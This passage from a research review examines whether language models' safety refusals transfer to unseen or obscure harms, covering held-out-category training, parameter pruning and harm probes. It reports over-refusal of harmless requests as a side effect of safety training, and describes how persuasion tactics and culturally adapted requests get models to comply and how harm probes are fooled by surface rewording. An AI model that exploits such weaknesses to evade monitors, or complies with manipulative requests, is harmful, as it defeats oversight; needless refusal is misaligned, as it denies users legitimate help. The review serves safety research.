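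That is a good reason to include local names in a test, but it is weaker evidence that being local matters, because swapping one generic name for another also changes which requests fail. The same study found that testing a single filling per template misses about half of the templates that can fail. If locality made no difference, the failures unique to one kind of name would split about evenly between local and generic names, and they nearly did. The right baseline would be how much the failures differ between two sets of generic names.

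*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) varies both language and setting. The benchmark has 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, and 670 of these come in four versions, which combine English or Korean text with American or Korean institutions and places. Native Korean speakers translated the tasks and replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart with similar keywords.

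Lee and colleagues scored responses against a list of yes-or-no questions about harmful content, with weights of 1 to 3 for how dangerous each item would be. A safe refusal scores 0. Any other response scores

risk = (sum of the weights of the harmful items present) / (sum of all the weights),

which they average over the tasks and multiply by 100. If a list has three items with weights 1, 2 and 3, and the response contains only the most dangerous one, its risk is 3/6, or 50 on the final scale.

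They expected the Korean setting to get around safeguards built mainly for Western harms. But in English, all 14 models had lower risk scores with Korean references than with American ones. Changing the setting lowered the score by 4 points on average, and changing the language from English to Korean lowered it by about 10. K-EXAONE, a Korean model, had the largest drop from the setting, at 12 points. That would fit the idea that a model responds more cautiously to harms that its training data covers well, but the general models from other countries also became more cautious, and their training data presumably covers the Korean references less well.

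Experts refined the persuasion tactics in the harmful tasks by testing them mostly on American models, and the tactics may have become less effective in a Korean setting. When Lee and colleagues removed the tactics and made direct requests, the average effect of language fell to only 0.9 points. Closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while open models complied 6.0 points more often. Models also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases nearly twice as often, so part of the apparent safety is general caution.

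Other Korean tests had different results. Lee and colleagues cite CAGE, which found that culturally adapted requests succeeded more often than direct translations, and KSAFE-MM, a benchmark with images, which found more failures with local content. KSAFE-MM includes new requests about sensitive Korean history and society. These have no American equivalent, so they are probably more obscure to foreign models than requests with a swapped institution, but they can't be matched with a famous counterpart.

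Language studies also contain both kinds of failure. Lee and colleagues examined cases with readable reasoning in which a model was safe in one version of a task and unsafe in another. In roughly a third of these cases, the model identified the manipulation in its reasoning and complied anyway. When the Korean version was the unsafe one, the reasoning in nearly half the cases showed no sign that the model had recognised the manipulation. These proportions don't carry over to requests in general, because recognising a manipulative tactic is different from recognising a hazard and the study's sample included only cases where the model was safe in one version and unsafe in the other.

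### How well the studies match severity

Lee and colleagues come closest to matching severity between famous and obscure hazards. Their paired versions keep the same intent, experts chose comparable institutions, and the scoring applies the same weights to both. *How I Aligned Your Model* matches the template but takes each severity label from the English original. It acknowledges that a local extremist group or slur can make a request more serious than its label suggests. The other studies do not match severity.

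| Study | Severity | What varies in place of measured fame | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Matched by substitution and shared weights | American or Korean setting | Yes, paired |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Assumed equal to the English original | Generic or local names | Yes, same templates |
| *SoSBench* | Hazards from official lists, not paired | Scientific field | No |
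| Li, Sun and colleagues | Labelled at four levels, not matched across categories | Medical category | No |
| Shao and colleagues | Groups differ in danger by design | Risky or reference compound | Yes, 200 compounds |
| DeLeeuw | Not matched | Taboo drug or hazardous biology | Yes, but few |

None of the six comparisons measures fame directly. The two best-matched comparisons change the country of a hazard, but a national institution can be foreign to a model without being obscure. The studies with more specialised hazards do not control for severity.

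Reanalysing MedHarm would be the quickest improvement, since its queries already have severity labels. A researcher with access could take the 451 critical queries, have specialists check the labels, and divide the queries into famous and obscure halves by page views. For a model like GPT-5.5, which answers about 4% of queries unsafely, the difference between halves of 225 would have a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. That is too coarse for the safest models, but enough to detect a gap close to the 35 points in the worked example.

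## Withholding harm categories from training to measure transfer

Most comparisons of famous and obscure hazards test finished models, and few developers publish their safety training data. When such a model refuses a request about an obscure hazard, it may be extending what it learned from other harms, or its developer may have trained it on that hazard. A researcher who does the safety training can find out which by removing a harm category, called the held-out category, from the training data and then testing the model on it.

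### How the experiment works

The researcher starts with a model that follows instructions but refuses very little. An ordinary chat model is unsuitable because its developer has already trained it to refuse most kinds of harm. If those refusals have weakened, a little further training can revive them, and in a held-out test this would look just like transfer. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), training on harmful examples weakened chat models' refusals, and training on a single safety example restored them. One example can't have taught those models about every kind of harm, so it must have revived what they had learned earlier.

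Next, the researcher trains the model on safety examples from one category, such as harassment, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Some requests belong to two categories. A request for help threatening a neighbour with poison involves both harassment and dangerous chemicals, so training on it would give the model practice on a held-out chemical category. The researcher therefore has to remove such requests from the training data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which looks for components that different harms share inside a model, filters both sets of prompts for each pair of categories. It removes prompts that overlap with the test category from the first set, and prompts that overlap with the first category from the test set. It skips any pair for which this leaves fewer than 50 prompts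 in the first set.

Finally, the researcher tests the narrowly trained model on the held-out category and compares it with two others. One is the starting model. The other is a broad model, trained on the same number of safety examples drawn from all the categories. If the numbers differed, the broad model might be safer only because it had more training. Let s, n and b be the rates of harmful answers from the starting, narrow and broad models. Then

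share transferred = (s − n) / (s − b).

A share of 0 means the narrow training had no effect on the held-out category, and a share of 1 means it worked as well as broad training. A model that refused every request would also get a high share, so the test needs harmless prompts too.

### Training on harassment or illegal acts

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on everyday instructions from Alpaca, with no separate safety training. This model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time.

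To make the safety examples, Del Pinal and colleagues took harmful prompts from an existing collection and recorded this model's answers. A much larger model, Hermes 3, then criticised and rewrote each answer over three rounds, following a written list of principles. One prompt asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, and the final answer was a refusal that gave moral reasons. The researchers did this with four lists. Three of them base moral judgement on an act's results (consequentialist), on duties (deontological) or on the character the act expresses (virtue). The fourth, the subordinate list, requires the model to serve human authority.

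The researchers trained 12 models, three on each of four lists. Each model had 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safety examples. A tenth were set aside for checking, so each model learned from about 900. The broad models' safety examples covered many kinds of harm, while each narrow model's covered only harassment or only illegal acts.

The held-out category was chemical and biological harms, including weapons, for the harassment models and misinformation for the illegal-acts models. Del Pinal and colleagues chose these pairs because the categories are far apart in meaning. Claude and Gemini each checked 700 candidate prompts per training category for overlap. The checks removed two harassment prompts and no illegal-acts prompts.

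The test used 240 HarmBench prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, and Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each answer harmful or safe. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged here over the four lists of principles. Bold marks the two held-out categories.

| Test category (prompts) | Starting model | Broad | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (42) | 97.6% | 10.1% | **39.3%** | 9.0% |
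| Misinformation (54) | 90.7% | 9.1% | 26.7% | **20.5%** |
| Cybercrime (52) | 89.2% | 12.4% | 32.5% | 15.4% |
| Illegal activities (53) | 93.2% | 6.7% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Harassment (21) | 85.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| Other harmful content (18) | 95.6% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| All (240) | 92.1% | 8.6% | 24.8% | 13.1% |

Training on harassment alone lowered the rate of harmful answers about chemical and biological harms by 58 points. Broad training lowered it by about 87 points, so about 0.67 of the reduction transferred. With training on illegal acts alone, 0.86 of the reduction transferred to misinformation. These effects are large given that training excluded the tested category. Even the least safe narrow model, trained on harassment with the subordinate list, had an overall harmful-answer rate of 35.8%, about 56 points below the starting model's.

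The narrow models were still much less safe than the broad ones. On chemical and biological harms, the harassment models gave harmful answers about four times as often as the broad models. Overall, every narrow model did worse than the broad model trained on the same list. The share transferred can be high even when a narrow model often gives harmful answers. For misinformation, it was highest with the subordinate list, at 0.93, but only because that list's broad model also did badly, giving harmful answers 24.1% of the time compared with 28.9% for the narrow model.

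The illegal-acts models did as well as the broad models on chemical and biological harms. This may not be transfer, because Del Pinal and colleagues screened the illegal-acts prompts only for misinformation, and requests about illegal drugs or weapons could have remained. The categories also overlap. One test prompt that they label chemical or biological is a question about where to buy party drugs, which fits the illegal-acts category equally well.

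Narrow training gave no advantage even in the category it covered. All four models trained only on illegal activities did slightly worse in that category than the corresponding broad models, even though the broad models were trained on far fewer examples from it.

With only 42 chemical and biological prompts, the margin of error for a single model could be as large as 15 percentage points. That is small next to a drop of 58 points, but it matters when comparing the lists of principles. Del Pinal and colleagues emphasise that the ranking changes, since the virtue list produced the safest broad model, but among the harassment models the consequentialist one was safest, at 18.5% against 22.0% for the virtue list. They conclude that developers should measure transfer separately from ordinary safety. The advice is sensible, but a gap of 3.5 points between single models is weak support for it.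 Their significance tests also count five answers to the same prompt as five independent results, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

### Why the refusals may have transferred

Training on harassment led the model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, which is evidence that it learned more than a list of topics. However, the gap between narrow and broad models suggests that some of the learning was specific to topics.

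These results are weaker evidence for a general concept of harm, because the safety test included no harmless prompts. The narrow models may have become cautious about anything unpleasant or technical. This is plausible because the model that Xue and colleagues trained on refusals began refusing even school maths problems. The narrow models did answer most questions about their ethical views, so they weren't refusing everything, but those questions don't sound dangerous and can't show whether the models would refuse harmless prompts that do.

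The training answers may also have taught the principle directly. Some of the rewritten answers state general rules, such as that intentionally harming others is never right. A model that learns this rule from a harassment example has learned something that also applies to weapons. Del Pinal and colleagues screened the prompts for overlap but do not describe screening the rewritten answers. The experiment also had no comparison group trained on a stock refusal without reasons, so it can't show how much of the transfer depended on the reasons.

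Del Pinal and colleagues favour an explanation based on pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text and safety training selects one of them. They tested this with 360 statements about ethics. The harassment model trained on the consequentialist list gave utilitarian answers to 84% of the relevant statements, up from 61% for the starting model. The one trained on the deontological list gave duty-based answers to 96%, up from 63%. Training on harassment prompts therefore shifted the models' answers about abstract ethics towards the theory behind the list used. However, the rewritten answers in the training data already use each theory's vocabulary, so the ethics questions were closer to that data than they seem.

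An earlier paper, *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024), found that models trained to unlearn a limited set of harmful answers also became less likely to produce harmful answers they had not trained on. The paper attributes this partly to similar internal representations and partly to phrases that harmful answers share, even ordinary ones like "Here's a plan". Transfer through shared phrases would probably help less with a specialist hazard, because a dangerous answer about one may read like normal technical writing.

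### The copyright exception

Del Pinal and colleagues left out HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text. They explain that even their broad models did "quite badly" on these requests, as did larger models with full safety training. They think this is probably because their training prompts lacked good copyright examples, but also suggest that the lists of principles may handle copyright poorly.

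If a lack of examples caused the copyright exception, it shows a limit on transfer, because the broad models learned to refuse many kinds of harm and this did not extend to copyright. But this explanation may not apply to the larger models, whose developers presumably had more varied safety data.

Copyright also differs from the other categories because a request for the lyrics of a popular song doesn't sound dangerous, and the same request would be lawful for an older song. A model could have a good general concept of harm as helping to hurt someone and still not apply it to copyright. The choice of judge may also explain part of the result, since Zhang found that verdicts on copyright are especially sensitive to how a judge's instructions are worded.

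Leaving out a category after seeing poor results makes the averages look better. Copyright requests make up about a fifth of HarmBench. If they had made up the same share of this test, the broad average would have been about 27% instead of 8.6% in the worst case, where the broad models fulfilled all of them. Del Pinal and colleagues do not publish the actual rate for these requests.

A second study found a similar exception in a filter that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained the filter once on all of a dataset's 16 risk topics and once without four topics chosen at random. These are its F1 scores on the four:

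| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Islam and Surdeanu call the copyright score "still reasonable" for an unseen topic, which seems generous. The dataset gives topic labels only to unsafe prompts, so the scores for single topics should include no false alarms. In that case F1 depends only on the share of unsafe prompts the filter catches, r:

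F1 = 2r / (1 + r).

An F1 of 87.3 then means that the filter caught about 77% of the copyright prompts, and 62.2 means that it caught about 45%.

The topics that held up were similar to topics in the remaining data. The filter never trained on false or misleading information, but it did train on causing material harm through misinformation. Violence and fraud also had similar topics in the data, such as hate speech and cyberattacks, while copyright had no obvious match. Only two systems were tested, but both results fit the idea that refusals extend most easily to harms that resemble the trained ones. A request about a specialist hazard in plain technical language may be more like copyright than violence, since it sounds ordinary.

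Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the filter doesn't depend on memorised words specific to each topic. It could still depend on words that signal harm in many topics, and its training method gives extra weight to words that occur mostly in unsafe prompts. But it probably doesn't just match words against a list, because the 86-million-parameter version, trained on the same dataset, wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

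### Transfer in models that already refuse

If refusal transfers easily, it may not matter much which category a developer trains on. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide some evidence for this in *C-ΔΘ*, although they were trying to strengthen refusal only in chosen categories. For each of five categories, they trained one copy of a model to begin its answers with a refusal and another to begin with agreement. They changed only a small set of the model's weights, then added the difference between the copies to the original model. They tested each edited model on all the categories in SORRY-Bench.

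Before editing, Llama-3.1-8B refused 75.0% of the requests. Afterwards it refused between 88.4% and 96.4%, depending on the category used for the edit. Gemma-3-4B went from 54.5% to between 77.0% and 87.0%. Two models and five categories gave ten cases where the edit and the test prompts came from the same category, and the matching edit did better than every other edit in only one of them. For example, Gemma refused 50% of requests for health advice after the health edit and 70% after the sexual content edit.

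The health figures are very imprecise. They are all multiples of 10, so each prompt probably accounts for 10 points. Kasliwal and colleagues also ran each condition only once.

A bigger problem is that both models already had safety training. The edits may have made existing refusals more frequent without extending them to anything new, as in *Safety at One Shot*. Some of the rise may also reflect general caution, because refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 1% or less to as much as 10.8% in Llama and 11.2% in Gemma.

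The reverse experiment also suggests that refusals of different harms are linked. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that removing a model's refusals in one domain can lower them in unrelated ones. Removing safety-related refusals reduced refusals in other domains, such as biased content, more than removing cybersecurity refusals did.

### Withholding a kind of request instead of a topic

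Refusals can fail to transfer even when the subject stays the same. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models that can answer questions about a picture or mark where something is in it. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-VL to refuse only harmful questions, and another to refuse only harmful requests to mark something.

Training on questions barely changed refusals of harmful marking requests. Training on marking requests increased refusals of both harmful marking requests and harmful questions, but the model also refused 55.0% of the harmless image questions in one benchmark. Transfer therefore occurred only from marking requests to questions, and testing only that direction would have led to a much more optimistic conclusion.

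The six categories in the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues allow 30 ordered pairs of a training category and a held-out one, and the experiment covers two of them. They acknowledge this limit and recommend testing many more.

### Tests that do not control the training data

Some studies make claims about transfer without removing anything from training. *aiXamine* (2026) compares released models' scores across harm categories and finds wide gaps. Grok 3, for example, scores above 90 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others. The study concludes that safety behaviours "fail to generalize". But the developer may have trained Grok 3 heavily on some categories and lightly on others, or some categories may have harder prompts. Uneven scores are a good reason to run a held-out experiment, but they don't show on their own whether refusals transfer.

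*ProGuard* (2025) removed half of the categories from the lists that safety filters use to classify harmful content. Most filters had trouble recognising when a harm lay outside the shortened list. This is a useful test of whether a filter notices that its list is incomplete, but the filters may have learned about the missing categories in training.

There seem to be no published held-out-category experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reviews six methods of safety training for these models and notes that all six address broad harmful categories. One of them, *STAR-1* (2025), sorts harmful instructions into eight categories and discards those that fit none. The discarded instructions are mainly harmless or disputed, but they could include an obscure harm that the sorting model failed to recognise.

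This gap matters because a reasoning model might transfer refusals better. It can work out what an unfamiliar request would lead to before deciding whether to refuse, whereas Del Pinal and colleagues' model answered immediately. But reasoning can't supply a fact about a hazard that the model never learned. The STAR-1 data would suit the experiment, since a researcher could retrain a model eight times, leaving out a different category each time. The starting model would again have to refuse few requests, but most public reasoning models have had at least some safety training.

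### From new categories to obscure harms

A category withheld from safety training still appears in the model's pretraining text. Mistral-7B's very probably included many passages that describe chemical weapons and political hoaxes as wrong. The HarmBench prompts used to test it mostly concern well-known harms, because HarmBench started from company policies. The experiment therefore changes the category while keeping the harms about equally well known, whereas a test of obscure harms has to compare well-known and obscure harms within the same category.

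Refusals can transfer well to a withheld category but poorly to obscure harms within the trained category. Suppose a model trained to refuse requests about well-known frauds complies with 5% of new requests about them, 20% of requests about well-known weapons, and 60% of requests about frauds that exist only within one small trade. A held-out-category test would measure the 20% but not the 60%. These rates could arise if the model knew that the weapons were dangerous but did not recognise the obscure frauds as frauds. The reverse is also plausible, because an obscure fraud still involves deceiving someone for money and so may be closer to the training examples than any weapon is.

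Training on a famous harm does not guarantee complete protection even against that harm. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop models from helping users make a bomb. Every defence they tested, including their own, failed in some circumstances.

Researchers could measure transfer to obscure harms by keeping Del Pinal and colleagues' method and changing what they hold out. They would sort the harms within each category by page views, then train one model on famous harms only and another on the same number of examples drawn from both famous and obscure harms. They would test both models on obscure harms that neither had trained on, matched in severity to a set of famous ones. The formula for the share transferred would still apply, with the famous-only model as the narrow model and the mixed one as the broad model.

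The starting model would need to know enough about the obscure hazards to recognise them, so a 7-billion-parameter model may be too small for specialist subjects. The researchers could check whether the model has this knowledge by adding a second version of each prompt that states the danger. They would again need harmless questions about equally obscure subjects.

The test would also need more than the 42 prompts that Del Pinal and colleagues had for chemical and biological harms. If the harmful-answer rates were 40% and 25%, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points with 400 distinct obscure prompts. With 42 prompts, the margin would be about 20 points, too large to distinguish the difference from chance.

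## Looking inside the model for a general concept of harm

When Del Pinal and colleagues trained a model to refuse requests about harassment, it also began to refuse requests about chemical weapons. It may have applied a general concept of harm, or it may have reacted to words and phrases that many harmful requests share, and its refusals would look the same either way. Researchers can read and change the numbers inside an open model, so they can check more directly whether it represents different harms in one way or in many, and whether its refusals depend on that representation.

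Nearly all of this research uses well-known harms from public datasets. It can still show what a refusal depends on, which affects how likely refusals are to extend to obscure harms.

### Activations, directions and parameters

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Its internal state at each layer is a set of numbers called activations, which differ from prompt to prompt. The model computes the activations using its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every prompt. Even a small model has billions of parameters.

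A list of activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If harmful prompts tend to lie on one side of that space and harmless ones on the other, the difference between the two averages gives a direction:

v = (average activation for harmful prompts) − (average activation for harmless prompts).

The farther a new prompt lies along v, the more it resembles the harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues ranked trigger words with a direction of this kind. Finding a direction shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers can steer the model by adding v to the activations while it reads a harmless prompt and seeing whether the response changes. They can also prune the model by setting some of its parameters to zero and seeing which abilities it loses.

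### Removing the parameters that produce harmful text

Orgad, Wei and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used pruning to find out which parameters a model needs to write harmful answers. They collected harmful answers to AdvBench prompts and measured how unlikely the model found each one:

L = −log p(answer | prompt).

A low L means that the model readily produces the answer. They then gave each parameter W an importance score, averaged over the examples:

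importance(W) = average of W × (∂L/∂W).

The slope ∂L/∂W is how fast L changes as W increases. The importance score, W × (∂L/∂W), estimates the effect of setting W to zero, which changes L by about the same amount in the opposite direction. If W is 0.5 and the slope is −0.02, the score is −0.01, so removing the parameter would raise L by about 0.01 and make the harmful answer about 1% less likely. A strongly negative score therefore means that the parameter helps to produce harmful text.

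Many such parameters also help produce ordinary text, so Orgad and colleagues scored the parameters again on everyday instructions from Alpaca and spared those that mattered most there. They set the rest of the most negatively scored parameters to zero, about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the total, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 parameters in a model with 8 billion.

The tests covered three models from the Llama and Qwen families and five categories of harm: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. A refusal doesn't show whether a model could have fulfilled the request, so the tests included conditions in which the unpruned models would comply. Pruning sharply reduced harmful output in all three models. It left most other abilities largely intact, though the models became worse at following instructions and refused more harmless requests.

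Removing the top-ranked parameters had more effect than removing the next-highest-ranked ones, and removing the same number of random parameters of similar size had almost no effect. Orgad and colleagues also tried the method on factual knowledge. Pruning the parameters behind trivia answers damaged harmful output at about the same rate as it damaged trivia answers, so the method doesn't cleanly isolate every ability.

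The result most relevant to transfer comes from choosing parameters with one category of harm and testing the model on another. Changing the parameters identified from malware answers also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and nearly all the other pairs of categories gave similar results. The parameter sets for different harms overlapped substantially but had almost no overlap with the set for trivia.

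This separation was much stronger in models with safety training. Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmful output by 92.2% in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 47.5% in the version with only pretraining, while losing at most 5 percentage points of trivia accuracy in each.

In Olmo 3's published checkpoints, the separation is much clearer after preference training than after supervised training. Pruning reduced harmful output by 38.5% after supervised training and by 94.1% after preference training, in a test where refusal couldn't explain the drop and trivia accuracy was allowed to fall by 0.10. This is surprising because Latif and colleagues found that supervised training accounted for nearly all of Olmo 3's improvement in safety and that preference training slightly reversed it. A model can apparently become good at refusing before this internal separation develops.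 Orgad and colleagues caution that nobody has yet run the controlled experiment needed to tell whether preference training causes the separation.

### Producing harmful text and recognising harm

A model may have shared parameters for many kinds of harmful output without having a general concept of harm. In the same study, Orgad and colleagues measured four abilities separately: producing a harmful answer, refusing a harmful request, explaining why a request is harmful, and saying whether it is harmful. Pruning the parameters for harmful answers left the other three abilities largely intact, and the parameters that mattered for each ability were mostly different. If a model can still recognise harm after losing the parameters it uses to write harmful text, those can't be the parameters it uses to recognise harm.

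*From Theft to Bomb-Making* suggested that harmful answers have phrases and formats in common. The shared parameters might matter in every category simply because they help to produce these.

The pruned models still responded normally to most harmless requests, but when they couldn't refuse a harmful one, they often produced repetitive or incoherent text. Such selective damage means that something in the model must treat malware and hate speech alike. This could be a general concept of harm, or it could be a long list of forbidden topics that all lead to the same parameters. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions about personal finance, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that the separated parameters are tied to topics the model has learned to refuse. If so, an answer about an obscure hazard might not depend on those parameters.

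A researcher could use the method to test this by pruning parameters chosen using well-known harms, then measuring the model's output on obscure hazards of equal severity. If the model still gave dangerous answers about the obscure hazards, it would be handling them like ordinary technical questions. The five categories in the existing tests are all well known, so the published results can't answer this question.

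### Probes that learn the dataset

Researchers usually look for recognition of harm with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations for a prompt, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the score is above a threshold, the probe labels the prompt harmful. The model itself doesn't change.

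In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to separate a set of harmful prompts from a set of harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets, which looks like good evidence that the models represent harm clearly.

Accuracy fell sharply on datasets not used in training. A probe trained on harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions correctly labelled 99.4% of the test prompts from its own datasets. But with activations from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, it labelled none of the HarmBench prompts as harmful, and with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy on AdvBench was 0.4%. The form of the prompts may explain part of this. The harmless training prompts were instructions from Alpaca, while the harmful ones, as the dataset's name suggests, were questions.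 AdvBench's prompts are all commands, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would label them harmless.

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on word counts alone, without using a language model. On prompts from the training datasets, their accuracy was 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. Harmful and harmless prompts in these datasets differ so much in vocabulary that a classifier can separate them without a concept of harm.

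Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly in the cases reported. The probes had therefore relied heavily on sentence structure. They also reacted to trigger words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

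*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a similar collapse, with the probe's AUROC falling from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

A probe that scores below 0.10 ranks the harmless prompt higher in more than nine pairs out of ten, whereas a probe that had lost all its information would score about 0.5. The edited prompts must therefore still have differed in some way that pushed the scores in the wrong direction. The result is good evidence that the probes depended on those words, but it doesn't show that the activations contained no other information about harm.

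In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace (2026) followed seven categories of harm through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3, including one from before training began, when the model couldn't know anything about harm. Even at that checkpoint, each category's direction had a very high AUROC on prompts from the training datasets. Each word has its own activations even in a model with random parameters, so differences in vocabulary were enough to separate the groups.

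They then had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. For some categories, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near the maximum even in the untrained model, so the rewording must have left some other clue. From supervised training onwards, directions also did well on the reworded prompts, which suggests that the trained model represents more than the original vocabulary. For violence and privacy, it is hard to say how much more, because the untrained model could already separate those prompts.

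### When the shortcut belongs to the probe

If a probe relies on trigger words, that doesn't prove that the model's refusals also rely on them. Activations contain information about a prompt's words, grammar, length and subject, because a model needs all of these to predict text. A probe trained on a few hundred examples uses whatever information separates those examples most easily, which may not be the information that determines whether the model refuses.

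Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of this difference. When they asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and for almost all the harmless ones. The models could therefore recognise the harm, even though probes trained on their activations had missed most of the harmful prompts.

This is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the models would recognise obscure harms, since AdvBench and HarmBench mostly contain famous ones. Asking a model whether a request is harmful may also help it detect something it would otherwise miss, as direct questions did in Shao and colleagues' chemistry study.

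*Latent Undertow* (2026) found another mismatch. In illustrative cases, small surface changes to a prompt made a probe fail while the model's response stayed essentially the same, so the error was entirely in the probe.

Accuracy can also make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose a probe labels any prompt with a score above 0.5 as harmful. On a new dataset, the harmful prompts score between 0.3 and 0.4 and the harmless ones between 0.1 and 0.2. The probe's accuracy on the harmful prompts is zero, but it ranks all of them above the harmless ones, for an AUROC of 1. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on each new dataset separately, so a badly placed threshold could have caused some of their most extreme drops in accuracy. It can't explain why harmless requests with the structure of harmful ones looked so much like harmful requests.

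Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *Latent Safety Probes*. They trained probes on one source of prompts, then tested them unchanged on another. The probes retained much of their accuracy, with an AUROC between 0.873 and 0.886, while a classifier that used only the words did little better than guessing, at 0.607. The difference in test data partly reconciles this result with that of Wang and colleagues, who found word counts nearly as good as probes on data from the training datasets, where shared vocabulary helps both.

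Li and colleagues' earlier tests allowed shortcuts. Some prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the correct label, and versions of the same request appeared in both the training and test data. In a later study, they fixed the numbering and kept all versions of each request in either the training or the test data.

Probes for other properties don't always depend on surface clues either. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for, then tested them on 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes were 79% accurate on the misleading aspect, compared with about 62% for two classifiers that used only the text. By contrast, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) found that filtering out telltale text lowered the AUROC of probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias by 8 to 38 points. How much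 a probe relies on surface clues seems to depend a good deal on the property and the training data.

### One harm direction or many

If a model has a general concept of harm, the directions that represent fraud, violence and malware inside it should be similar. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B and compared their weights. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation.

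The comparison was flawed, so this is weaker support for a general concept than it looks. All 55 probes used Alpaca prompts as their harmless examples, and anything unusual about those prompts would push all the probes in the same direction. The shared direction could therefore mean "harmful" or just "unlike Alpaca". Each probe also learned from only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. Average accuracy on new datasets was only 65%, and the words that scored highest on the weapons probe in one layer included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were still accurate, so a single direction can't have contained all the relevant information.

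Maruyama and Pace found a less unified concept of harm in Olmo 3. The directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs stayed fairly close together throughout training. The privacy direction was the clearest outlier, and hate speech and discrimination fell in between. All the categories were related to a general harm direction, but they never merged into it. Some of this arrangement was already present in the untrained model, so part of it probably reflects shared vocabulary.

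Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tried to separate what harms have in common from what is specific to each. For each of 11 categories, they built 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and sentence forms. In one pair, the harmful prompt was about using a stolen ID to claim someone else's tax refund, and the harmless one was about filing for one's own. Matched prompts are a much better control than taking all the harmless prompts from Alpaca, though the harmful prompts still contained words such as "stolen".

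Park and colleagues calculated a direction v_c for each category and a general direction v_g from pairs drawn from all the categories. They then removed the general part from each category's direction:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · u) u, where u = v_g / |v_g|.

In two dimensions, if u is (1, 0) and v_c is (3, 4), the general part is (3, 0) and the remainder r_c is (0, 4). The remainder contains whatever distinguishes that category's harmful prompts from its harmless ones but isn't part of the general direction at that layer.

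They tested whether the remainder carried information about harm or only about the topic by adding it to three models' activations for a harmless request and asking the models whether that request could cause harm. The remainders for hate and adult content made the models far more likely to say yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and the rest, including malware and fraud, had little effect. The order of the categories by size of effect was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

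So these models seem to have both a general harm signal and extra signals for some categories. The extra signals are strongest for hate and adult content, and many of the highest-ranked words in Zhang and colleagues' test also came from those two categories. The extra signals might partly represent vocabulary, since the prompt pairs didn't control for it.

The extra signals also seem to contribute to the general one. When Park and colleagues added a category's remainder at one layer, the activations in later layers usually moved closer to the general harm direction, and by more than when they added random directions. A model might therefore recognise some harms through category-specific signals before it registers them as harmful in general. If a hazard has no such signal, the model would have to recognise it some other way.

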